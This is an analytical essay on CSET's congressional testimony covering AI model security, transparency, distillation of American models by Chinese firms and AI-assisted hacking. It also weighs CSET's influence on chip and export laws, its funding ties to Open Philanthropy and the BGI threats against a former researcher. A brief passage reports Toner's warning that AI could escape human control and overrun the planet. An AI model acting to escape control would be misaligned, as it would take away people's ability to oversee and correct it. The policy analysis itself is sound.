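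The secrets most worth protecting were the trained models, the methods used to build them, the training data and the designs of AI chips. A trained model is a file of numbers called weights, and anyone who steals the file gets the model's abilities without paying to develop them. The government and public most needed to know how models performed in tests of their abilities and dangers, what goals companies trained them to pursue, how companies managed risk and how much they used AI in their own research. Employees also needed a safe way to report concerns. When information the government or public needed was also worth keeping secret, a company could report to the government through secure channels or let independent auditors into its offices under a nondisclosure agreement.

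When Representative Jamie Raskin of Maryland read Toner's 2024 proposals back to her, she dropped one difficult item, saying she "would not necessarily advocate for transparency over training data", according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Protecting Our Edge* (2025). This made her position more consistent, but it offered little to writers and artists who want to know whether a company trained its models on their work.

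The subcommittee's chairman, Darrell Issa of California, said Congress could not force companies to reveal trade secrets "under the guise of transparency". He called a court's protective order "just a promise", a description that could also apply to an auditor's nondisclosure agreement.

John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law at the University of California, Los Angeles, objected to part of a 2023 executive order, since revoked, that would have required some developers to tell the government how they protected their model weights. He said a database of those measures would become "a target list" for foreign spies, who would break into it and learn how to get into the companies. His objection also applied to Toner's testimony, which had called for more transparency about, among other things, companies' "safety and security risk management practices." But when Hank Johnson, the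 subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked whether disclosure rules could avoid exposing trade secrets, Villasenor said they generally could, depending on the sector.

In written testimony, Toner (2026) pointed out that the companies already store this sensitive information, where spies can try to steal it, so Congress should ask how much risk another copy would add. That is a fair question about one company's records on a classified network, but a file describing every leading developer's defenses would be worth more to a spy than any single company's records. On-site audits avoid creating such a file, so they are her best answer to Villasenor, though the public has to trust the auditors' conclusions.

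Her claim is most convincing for the goals companies give their models, since OpenAI and Anthropic already publish versions of these. It is also convincing for most test results, although she told Raskin that findings about a model's hacking ability might have to go to the government first. It is harder to defend for security measures, and perhaps for research automation, where a detailed account could show competitors which methods were working.

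Toner told Representative Thomas Massie of Kentucky that companies' security collaboration with the government should most likely stay voluntary. She went further on transparency, saying the government could use existing powers to compel disclosure if necessary.

### Distillation and the race with China

At the same hearing, Toner disagreed with Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies about how DeepSeek had caught up so quickly. Jensen called it "straight-up stealing". Toner said DeepSeek appeared to have used distillation, a technique also common among American developers, as one small part of a process that included real innovation. Both thought it was unclear whether distillation was legal.

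Distillation uses the outputs of a stronger AI model, the "teacher", to improve a weaker one, the "student". A developer sends the teacher many questions or tasks, saves the answers and trains the student on them. Google distills its large Gemini models into the smaller, cheaper Flash versions. Researchers also distill other companies' models, and those companies usually don't object if the researchers don't intend to compete with them. The student can acquire some of the teacher's abilities, but its developer never gets the teacher's weights and still has to do the rest of the training.

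By the time Toner testified to the full Senate Judiciary Committee on April 22, 2026, she thought there was "strong" evidence that Chinese companies were distilling American models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all reported it in the preceding months. Anthropic, whose report was the most detailed, said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million interactions that it judged to be distillation attempts. The three American companies said this broke their terms of service, which forbid customers from using a model's outputs to build a competing model.

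These reports came from companies that wanted protection from the competitors they accused. The numbers also measure how much the Chinese companies took but don't show how much it helped them. Toner herself said that public information did not show how important distillation was, and that it was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers kept up.

Later analysts disagreed about how much weight to give it. An analysis in War on the Rocks (2026) supported Toner, attributing R1's efficiency mainly to a change in DeepSeek's training method and concluding that a crackdown would slow Chinese progress but not stop it. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, put more emphasis on the danger, describing a Chinese campaign to extract American AI capabilities as a national security threat.

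Toner also wanted senators to consider other kinds of theft. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messages and took information about its methods. In January 2026 a court convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, of stealing confidential files from Google, many of them about its AI chips. In April hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to American AI companies. Toner did not attribute the OpenAI and Mercor breaches to China, so they are better evidence of weak security than of Chinese espionage.

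She therefore warned against measures aimed only at distillation. Stricter monitoring can block legitimate customers, and staff looking for distillation have less time to look for Chinese hackers using the same models. The day after the hearing, the White House science office issued a memorandum devoted to distillation. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy went further in *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), calling for policies that link distillation to China's access to advanced chips.

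Toner's first recommendation at the hearing was that the government clarify antitrust guidance, because companies were "pretty wary" of discussing their defenses with one another, according to IPWatchdog's *Broader Concerns Over AI Emerge in Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2026). In her written testimony, she also asked companies and the government to share more threat information, and intelligence agencies to find out whether Beijing was coordinating the distillation. She said companies might need more legal freedom to vet and monitor employees with access to secrets, but she wanted "a scalpel", not "a sledgehammer of anti-immigrant measures". She urged Congress to press companies on cybersecurity and to pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill from the committee's chairman, Chuck Grassley.

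Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri questioned whether these companies deserved help. He said they claimed they had to ignore other people's intellectual property to beat China, but their own goals might be "every bit as nefarious" as those of foreign competitors. He asked what good winning would do if the companies put millions of Americans out of work and took everyone's data. Toner had already told Senator Dick Durbin of Illinois that the government had remarkably little involvement in such an important technology. She doubted some of the companies' timelines, but told Hawley they might well achieve their goals within ten years.

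Toner then said that, as things stood, the winner of any race between the two countries "is the AI". She still thought it "very important" for the American industry to stay ahead, but said a lead would be worthless if AI ended up "overrunning the entire planet" (CSET, 2026). Hawley was mainly worried about what the companies would do to workers and property rights, while Toner was worried that they might lose control of AI. Both concerns were reasons for more government involvement, so a senator hostile to the companies and a witness who wanted to protect their secrets could agree on it.

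### Lohn on theft and cybersecurity

Eight days later, Andrew Lohn, the CSET senior fellow who had served on the National Security Council staff, testified to the U.S.-China Commission. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) began by observing that the two countries were pursuing different goals in AI. American companies wanted the most capable AI at almost any cost. Chinese developers wanted theirs to be widely used, so they gave away models that were good enough for many purposes.

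This gave China reasons both for and against stealing. Beijing blocked American AI services and had not yet bought any of the chips Washington had recently agreed to sell. It wanted to support its own industry and feared that foreign systems could be cut off in a crisis, spread American views or contain hidden sabotage. Yet Chinese companies had smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of chips, and the government had used rewards and threats to bring AI researchers to China.

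Lohn thought the incentive to steal AI models was growing as they became better at hacking. Anthropic had not released its new Mythos model to the public, so China would have to steal it to learn what it could do. That gives a model's test results some intelligence value, and it supports Toner's view that the government should sometimes see those results before the public does.

He was less certain whether AI would help attackers or defenders more. AI can find software flaws and help write patches, but installing patches is slow because some systems cannot easily be shut down and a bad patch can crash a computer. Meanwhile, attackers can study a new patch to work out which flaw it fixes, then attack anyone who has not installed it. AI speeds this up, so an American lead in finding flaws could end up helping China's hackers. One Chinese attacker had already combined about twenty AI models,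 using Anthropic's technology, to attack real targets. The techniques were ordinary, but the AI could try many of them, and layered defenses work less well against an attacker that keeps probing for gaps.

AI could also help organizations correct the basic mistakes behind most major breaches, such as default passwords and unencrypted data. Lohn concluded that attackers were still mostly experimenting, while defenders were starting to struggle with the number of flaws AI was finding for them. He called a large increase in China's hacking power "more hypothetical than realized".

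Toner had asked Congress to push companies to improve their cybersecurity, but Lohn went further and recommended specific federal requirements. As a way to spare small companies, he pointed to a California law that covers developers with large computing budgets or at least $500 million in revenue. If Congress could not pass such requirements, he thought the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) might be able to issue binding rules, as another agency had done for pipelines and railways. He also said CISA was short of staff after layoffs.

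Lohn had no comparable solution for distillation, because it was unclear whether laws on hacking, copyright or economic espionage prohibited it. He also told the commissioners that companies found some of it difficult to detect, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Taking a Bigger Byte* (2026). He suggested acting "more upstream", closer to the attackers. Joseph Lin, chief executive of the company Twenty, had just urged continuous cyber operations against Chinese hackers. Lohn mostly agreed with Lin that China had grown bolder, but he doubted it was ready to cut off American power or water, because the United States might respond with more than a cyberattack.

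Lohn's broadest recommendation was that Congress demand assurances from AI developers that they could protect their technology before giving them public support. The developers were asking for energy, water, financial backing and relief from regulation while warning that China was "freeloading" on American investment.

He did not say what would count as an assurance. To judge one, the government would need to know how a company protects its models, and Villasenor did not want that information collected in one place. Toner's on-site auditors could check how a company protects its model weights without creating a central file. They would have more trouble with distillation, which works through the same access that paying customers use.

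## Has the advice changed policy, and how independent is it?

CSET's witnesses have given Congress dozens of recommendations since 2019. It is hard to trace what became of those recommendations because most of the evidence comes from CSET's own annual reports, and Congress rarely records whose idea a provision was.

### What counts as influence

In the report on its first three years, CSET listed several kinds of "policy impact" together: invitations to testify, citations by bodies such as the White House and the Congressional Research Service, requests for help with bills, and provisions that became law after its experts advised on them.

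These four kinds of evidence differ in strength. An invitation shows that one party on a committee wanted to hear from the witness. A citation shows that someone found the research useful, perhaps to support a conclusion they had already reached. A request for help with a bill is stronger evidence, because it usually comes from the people working on the text. The strongest evidence would be a law containing a proposal that CSET made first.

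CSET usually doesn't claim that its advice changed policy. It said its experts "provided advice on provisions" of defense and intelligence acts that became law, but didn't say whether the advice had changed them. In its 2023 report, CSET said that research by Luke Koslosky had informed a bill on AI literacy training, which members of Congress had only recently introduced.

Some of the citations came from people close to CSET. In June 2021 the White House cited its research on the chip workforce extensively, four months after Jason Matheny had left CSET for a White House post. Matheny had also served on the National Security Commission on AI, a temporary body created by Congress, which cited CSET in its final report. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reports that the Center for a New American Security, another think tank on CSET's list, has received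 money from CSET's main funder, Open Philanthropy. These citations are weaker evidence than citations from people with no ties to CSET, though the research may well have deserved the attention.

Counts of testimonies are even weaker evidence of influence. Of the "8 testimonies" that CSET reported for 2023, five were before congressional committees, two by Dewey Murdick and one each by Jenny Jun, Anna Puglisi and William Hannas. The House Judiciary Committee's hearing record (2023) confirms Hannas's testimony. Puglisi and Dahlia Peterson also testified to the U.S.-China Commission on February 24 about education and workforce training in China.

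That makes seven. The eighth may be a June 29 session where CSET researchers and alumni spoke to the National Academies, a private body that advises the government on science, for a study of international talent programs. CSET says they "testified" there too. Its highlights also say that three staff members "participated" in Senator Schumer's AI Insight Forums in December, so the total may include the National Academies session but not the forums, which were held with senators.

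### The chip laws

CSET has claimed a part in two laws. The CHIPS for America Act became law without funding on January 1, 2021, as part of the annual defense act. The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 supplied the money. In its three-year report, CSET said Congress had incorporated the center's findings and recommendations into the 2021 law. Two years later it said, more modestly, that its early work had "laid part of the groundwork" for the 2022 law.

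The dates weaken the earlier claim. Senators introduced the CHIPS for America Act in June 2020. CSET had already published a paper on why AI chips matter, but its main supply chain reports came out in January 2021, the month the act became law. Matheny testified in favor of domestic chipmaking in September 2020, also after the bill was introduced. The provision closest to CSET's thinking is a fund for working with allied governments on common chip policies. The original bill included a version of that fund, so CSET could have inspired it only through private advice before June 2020. CSET says congressional offices asked for its recommendations on the act, but it has not published what it told them.

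The groundwork claim is easier to accept. In July 2021 Will Hunt urged the House Intelligence Committee to fund the act, and Congress did so a year later. But more powerful groups wanted the same thing. A pandemic chip shortage was forcing carmakers to stop production lines. The Semiconductor Industry Association lobbied for the money, and the National Security Commission on AI had also called for federal support for chip factories. CSET says it built relationships with key people in Congress and the executive branch as the shortage became front-page news.

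CSET overstates its role when it says its research was the first to highlight the importance of cutting-edge chips to AI research and to economic and national security. In January 2017, two years before CSET opened, President Obama's science advisers warned that Chinese industrial policy threatened both the American chip industry and national security. CSET has a better case for saying it was early to connect chips with AI.

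Matheny, Khan and Hunt all asked Congress to let more foreign scientists and engineers settle in the United States. In February 2022 the House passed a version of the chip bill that would have exempted many foreigners with science and engineering doctorates from the limits on green cards. The final law kept the chip subsidies, which a large industry was demanding, but left out the exemption, which many Republicans opposed. CSET's work on immigration was nevertheless cited often. CSET reported "significant uptake" by the Trump and Biden administrations, and in 2023 the National AI Advisory Committee highlighted its immigration recommendations.

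### Export controls

CSET says its work "helped inform thinking across multiple administrations" on keeping chipmaking equipment from China. That is plausible, although the policy is older than the center. American officials began pressing the Dutch government in 2018 to stop ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China.

On October 7, 2022, the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. It acted alone at first, although Khan had told senators that unilateral controls would not secure the American lead. The Netherlands and Japan added their own restrictions in 2023, which gave the administration part of the allied approach Khan had recommended.

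Khan may have had more influence as an official than as a witness. His detail to the National Security Council had begun by the end of 2021. If it lasted the usual two years, he was there when the administration wrote the October 2022 rules. That would have given him a more direct say than five minutes of testimony to a committee, though it would not show which parts of the rules he shaped.

After October 2022, CSET studied a gap in the controls that let Chinese companies rent computing power abroad from cloud providers that owned the restricted chips. Its researchers published a two-part series on what the government could do about this under existing law, and later a detailed explanation of the revised controls of October 2023. Officials and companies could use this work whether or not CSET had any part in the original decision.

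### Investments, spending and military contracts

In February 2023, CSET researchers Emily Weinstein and Ngor Luong identified more than 160 American investors in Chinese AI companies and called for more detailed data on those investments. That August, President Biden ordered the Treasury Department to ban some American investments in Chinese chips, quantum technology and AI, and to make investors report others.

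CSET says only that the order "reflected some of the same policies" that Weinstein and Luong had recommended. The order does resemble their advice, since a reporting requirement helps fill the gap they had found in the data. But senators had introduced a bill in 2021 to screen such investments, and CSET says the report came out "at the height of policymaker debates". The report probably gave officials better numbers for a policy they were already considering.

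CSET's correction of the $70 billion estimate of China's yearly AI research spending is harder to connect to any decision. If people in Washington stopped repeating the number, the correction was useful, but that would not appear in any law. To show a change in policy, CSET would need to find officials who had planned to act on the larger figure and then reconsidered. The correction is better evidence of independence, because a center that wanted more federal money for AI research could have found the inflated figure useful.

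The most recent case is the 2025 study of nearly 3,000 Chinese military contract awards. CSET said in its report for that year that the study had "informed congressional oversight efforts" on advanced chip exports to China, but did not name a hearing, letter or bill. Representative John Moolenaar spoke at the related conference, so the work had reached at least one important member. Policy then loosened, at least for some chips. By April 2026, when Andrew Lohn testified to the U.S.-China Commission, Washington had agreed to sell China chips that Beijing had not yet bought.

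Chinese officials also seem to have paid attention to CSET's work. In May 2023, news reports linked new Chinese limits on foreign access to data to research by American think tanks, including CSET. That is a sign of influence, but not one CSET would have wanted, because its researchers depend on such data.

### The rule against advocacy

CSET's *Funding Policy* states, "We do not advocate for policies". The center says it provides data and analysis and does not lobby for specific actions, although its publications may include researchers' assessments of what would promote security.

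The testimony is hard to reconcile with the ordinary meaning of those words. Hunt told Congress to fund the CHIPS for America Act. Helen Toner urged senators in April 2026 to pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. In 2025 three CSET analysts wrote in The Hill that Congress would "effectively shoot itself in the foot" if it stopped states from regulating AI. Murdick had described one of CSET's two main goals as work that "influences policy outcomes".

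CSET could answer that its researchers give their own professional judgments and that the center has no official position on any bill. Toner made that distinction in September 2024, when she told senators she was speaking for herself. The distinction is harder to maintain when the speaker runs the center, as she did by 2026. Under federal tax law, a charity can generally publish nonpartisan research that reaches a conclusion about a bill, or answer a committee's written request for advice, and neither counts as lobbying. CSET's rule makes sense as a promise not to lobby in this narrow sense, but "we do not advocate" suggests a broader promise.

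A ban on lobbying also leaves open whether funders influence the research. CSET says its agenda comes from policymakers' questions and from subjects its own staff identify. Employees must tell their managers about outside interests that might overlap with their work. CSET keeps these disclosures in an internal register, reviews them regularly and can take a researcher off a project. These rules are sensible for individual conflicts of interest, such as an employee owning shares in a chip company, but they do not address a center's dependence on one foundation.

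### Open Philanthropy's network

In October 2023 Politico published an investigation of Open Philanthropy's influence on AI policy in Washington. Open Philanthropy gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), which summarized the findings for Fortune, reported that the foundation was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were helping Schumer lead the Senate's work on AI, each had a fellow. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come directly from OpenAI.

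Politico's sources objected that Open Philanthropy had a conflict of interest because of its ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics feared that its concern with long-term dangers would distract Congress from rules that would restrict those companies immediately.

Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that the foundation was separate from Horizon, the organization that ran the fellowship. He also denied that the foundation had a say in screening, training or placing the fellows, according to The New American, a partisan magazine. But he confirmed that Horizon had started the program as a consultant to Open Philanthropy and had worked that way until it could set up its own legal entity and pay the fellows directly.

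Lazzaro's summary does not mention CSET, but critics have extended the objection to the center because of its funding and its ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and treats an AI catastrophe as one of its main concerns. Toner worked at Open Philanthropy before she helped plan CSET. In its 2023 report, CSET described its approach as "independent of government, funder or ideological perspectives".

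Most of CSET's testimony does not fit the criticism that the center neglects immediate harms. In 2023, Murdick asked Congress to collect reports of harm from AI and to examine its use in criminal sentencing. Toner's warnings about losing control of AI fit the criticism better. CSET also surveyed more than 400 AI researchers and used the results to argue that talented people may matter more to progress than extra computing power, which complicates the case for governing AI mainly by controlling chips.

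CSET's independence is harder to judge on chips. Matsakis reported that some of the new AI policy groups, most of them linked to effective altruism, wanted tighter limits on chip exports to China. CSET's work on export controls therefore matched the goals of groups close to its funder. The funder may have influenced the work, or it may have chosen to support researchers who already shared its views. Either way, when lawmakers heard the same recommendation from several of these groups, the opinions were not fully independent. Matsakis argued that lawmakers would need to consider views from outside this circle.

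These connections could have overlapped at the AI Insight Forums of December 2023. Schumer organized the forums with the three senators whose offices had the fellows, and the guests included three people from CSET. There is no evidence that the fellows arranged the invitations, and CSET's knowledge of Chinese AI was reason enough to invite its people. But a senator could have received advice from a staff member and an outside expert without realizing that one foundation was helping to pay both.

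CSET's own staff moves raise the same question. When it announced Open Philanthropy's second large grant in 2021, CSET pointed out that former employees were working at the National Security Council, the White House science office and Congress, while current employees held fellowships in the legislative and executive branches. CSET saw these moves as proof that it was training good public servants, though a critic could cite them as proof that one donor had a large presence in government. CSET relied on the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to temporarily assign staff to federal agencies. Lazzaro said the same law made the Open Philanthropy fellowships possible.

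Murdick promised in the 2023 report to diversify CSET's funding. The current donor list includes Google.org, Microsoft, Apple, Scale AI, Nvidia and a safety fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by leading AI companies. These donors have a more direct commercial interest in CSET's subjects than Open Philanthropy does. Most of the corporate gifts are small (Nvidia gave less than $15,000), but Google.org gave $2 million. CSET announced that gift a month before Toner discussed how to protect Google and its competitors from distillation, though she had already called for protecting AI companies' secrets in May 2025.

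The donor list has also become less informative about Open Philanthropy, the main donor. Open Philanthropy is still the only donor in the top band, but that band now starts at $10 million instead of $100 million, so readers cannot tell how much more it gives than the others.

### BGI's threats against a CSET author

The most serious public complaint about CSET's independence came from Anna Puglisi, a former CSET researcher, and concerned China and Georgetown, not Open Philanthropy. On May 9, 2024, after she had left, CSET published her report on BGI, a Chinese genomics company, and MGI, a maker of gene sequencing machines that began as part of BGI. She argued that most of their shareholders had direct or indirect ties to the Communist Party, that Chinese government funds had invested in both companies, and that their leaders' careers overlapped with the state.

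BGI's lawyers wrote to Puglisi on June 17, accusing her of defamation and demanding that she and CSET retract the report. MGI's lawyers demanded changes in July. Puglisi (2024) made the letters public on September 19 in *Testimony before the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party*. She told the members that Georgetown had promised to support her but had "to this point refused to indemnify" her, that is, to cover the cost of her defense. She called this "elite capture", meaning that China had gained influence over leading American institutions.

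She also said colleagues had met the report with "scathing opposition", even though five peer reviewers and a fact check had cleared it. They told her she was inflexible in her thinking and called some of her points a "dog-whistle". They also asked her to remove passages about the weaknesses of Western financial data on Chinese companies, data that other CSET researchers used. She found the internal comments remarkably similar to the companies' later objections. She said Murdick had given her email address to a Chinese official in September 2023, and that a diplomat at the Chinese embassy then wrote to criticize her earlier testimony.

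Murdick responded on LinkedIn after the hearing that CSET and Georgetown "stand fully behind the report" and would defend it and its authors if the letters led to formal legal action. According to National Review's *Ex-Georgetown Researcher Claims School Has Withheld Support amid Chinese Biotech Firm’s Threats* (2024), he said that the university had already told Puglisi this, and that she had declined its lawyers and hired her own. He defended CSET's difficult reviews as essential to this kind of work.

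Both accounts can be largely true, because Georgetown was offering its own lawyers, while Puglisi wanted it to pay for hers. She had good reason to want separate counsel, since her interests might differ from the university's, especially after colleagues had attacked the report in internal review. But the offer means that Georgetown had not simply abandoned her. CSET had also published the report despite the objections, which counts against the idea that it was trying to suppress her findings. The review comments are not public, so outsiders cannot judge whether her colleagues were rigorous or timid.

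BGI told National Review that it was a private company owned by its founders and executives, and compared Chinese government investment in its shares to American pension funds buying stock. It also quoted the "dog-whistle" remark against Puglisi, who had disclosed it herself to show the opposition she faced.

At the hearing, members treated the letters as part of a Chinese campaign to silence critics. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi described how the Chinese carmaker BYD sued the advocate Scott Paul, who spent years in court and lost his insurance as a result. A researcher who is sued may need documents from China to prove a statement true, and Chinese law can prevent their release. Jill Goldenziel, a law scholar at the National Defense University, was more cautious, saying that some of these suits might be ordinary business litigation and that nobody yet knew whether Beijing was systematically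 behind them, according to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *How the CCP Uses the Law to Silence Critics* (2024).

Neither company had sued Puglisi by late September 2024. CSET did not retract the report, which was still on its website in July 2026. On June 8, 2026, the Pentagon again named BGI and MGI on its list of Chinese military companies. The listing shows that the government shared some of her concerns, but it does not confirm her findings about who controls the companies. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), a court later found that the Pentagon's reasons for adding another biotechnology company, WuXi, to the same list were factually deficient.
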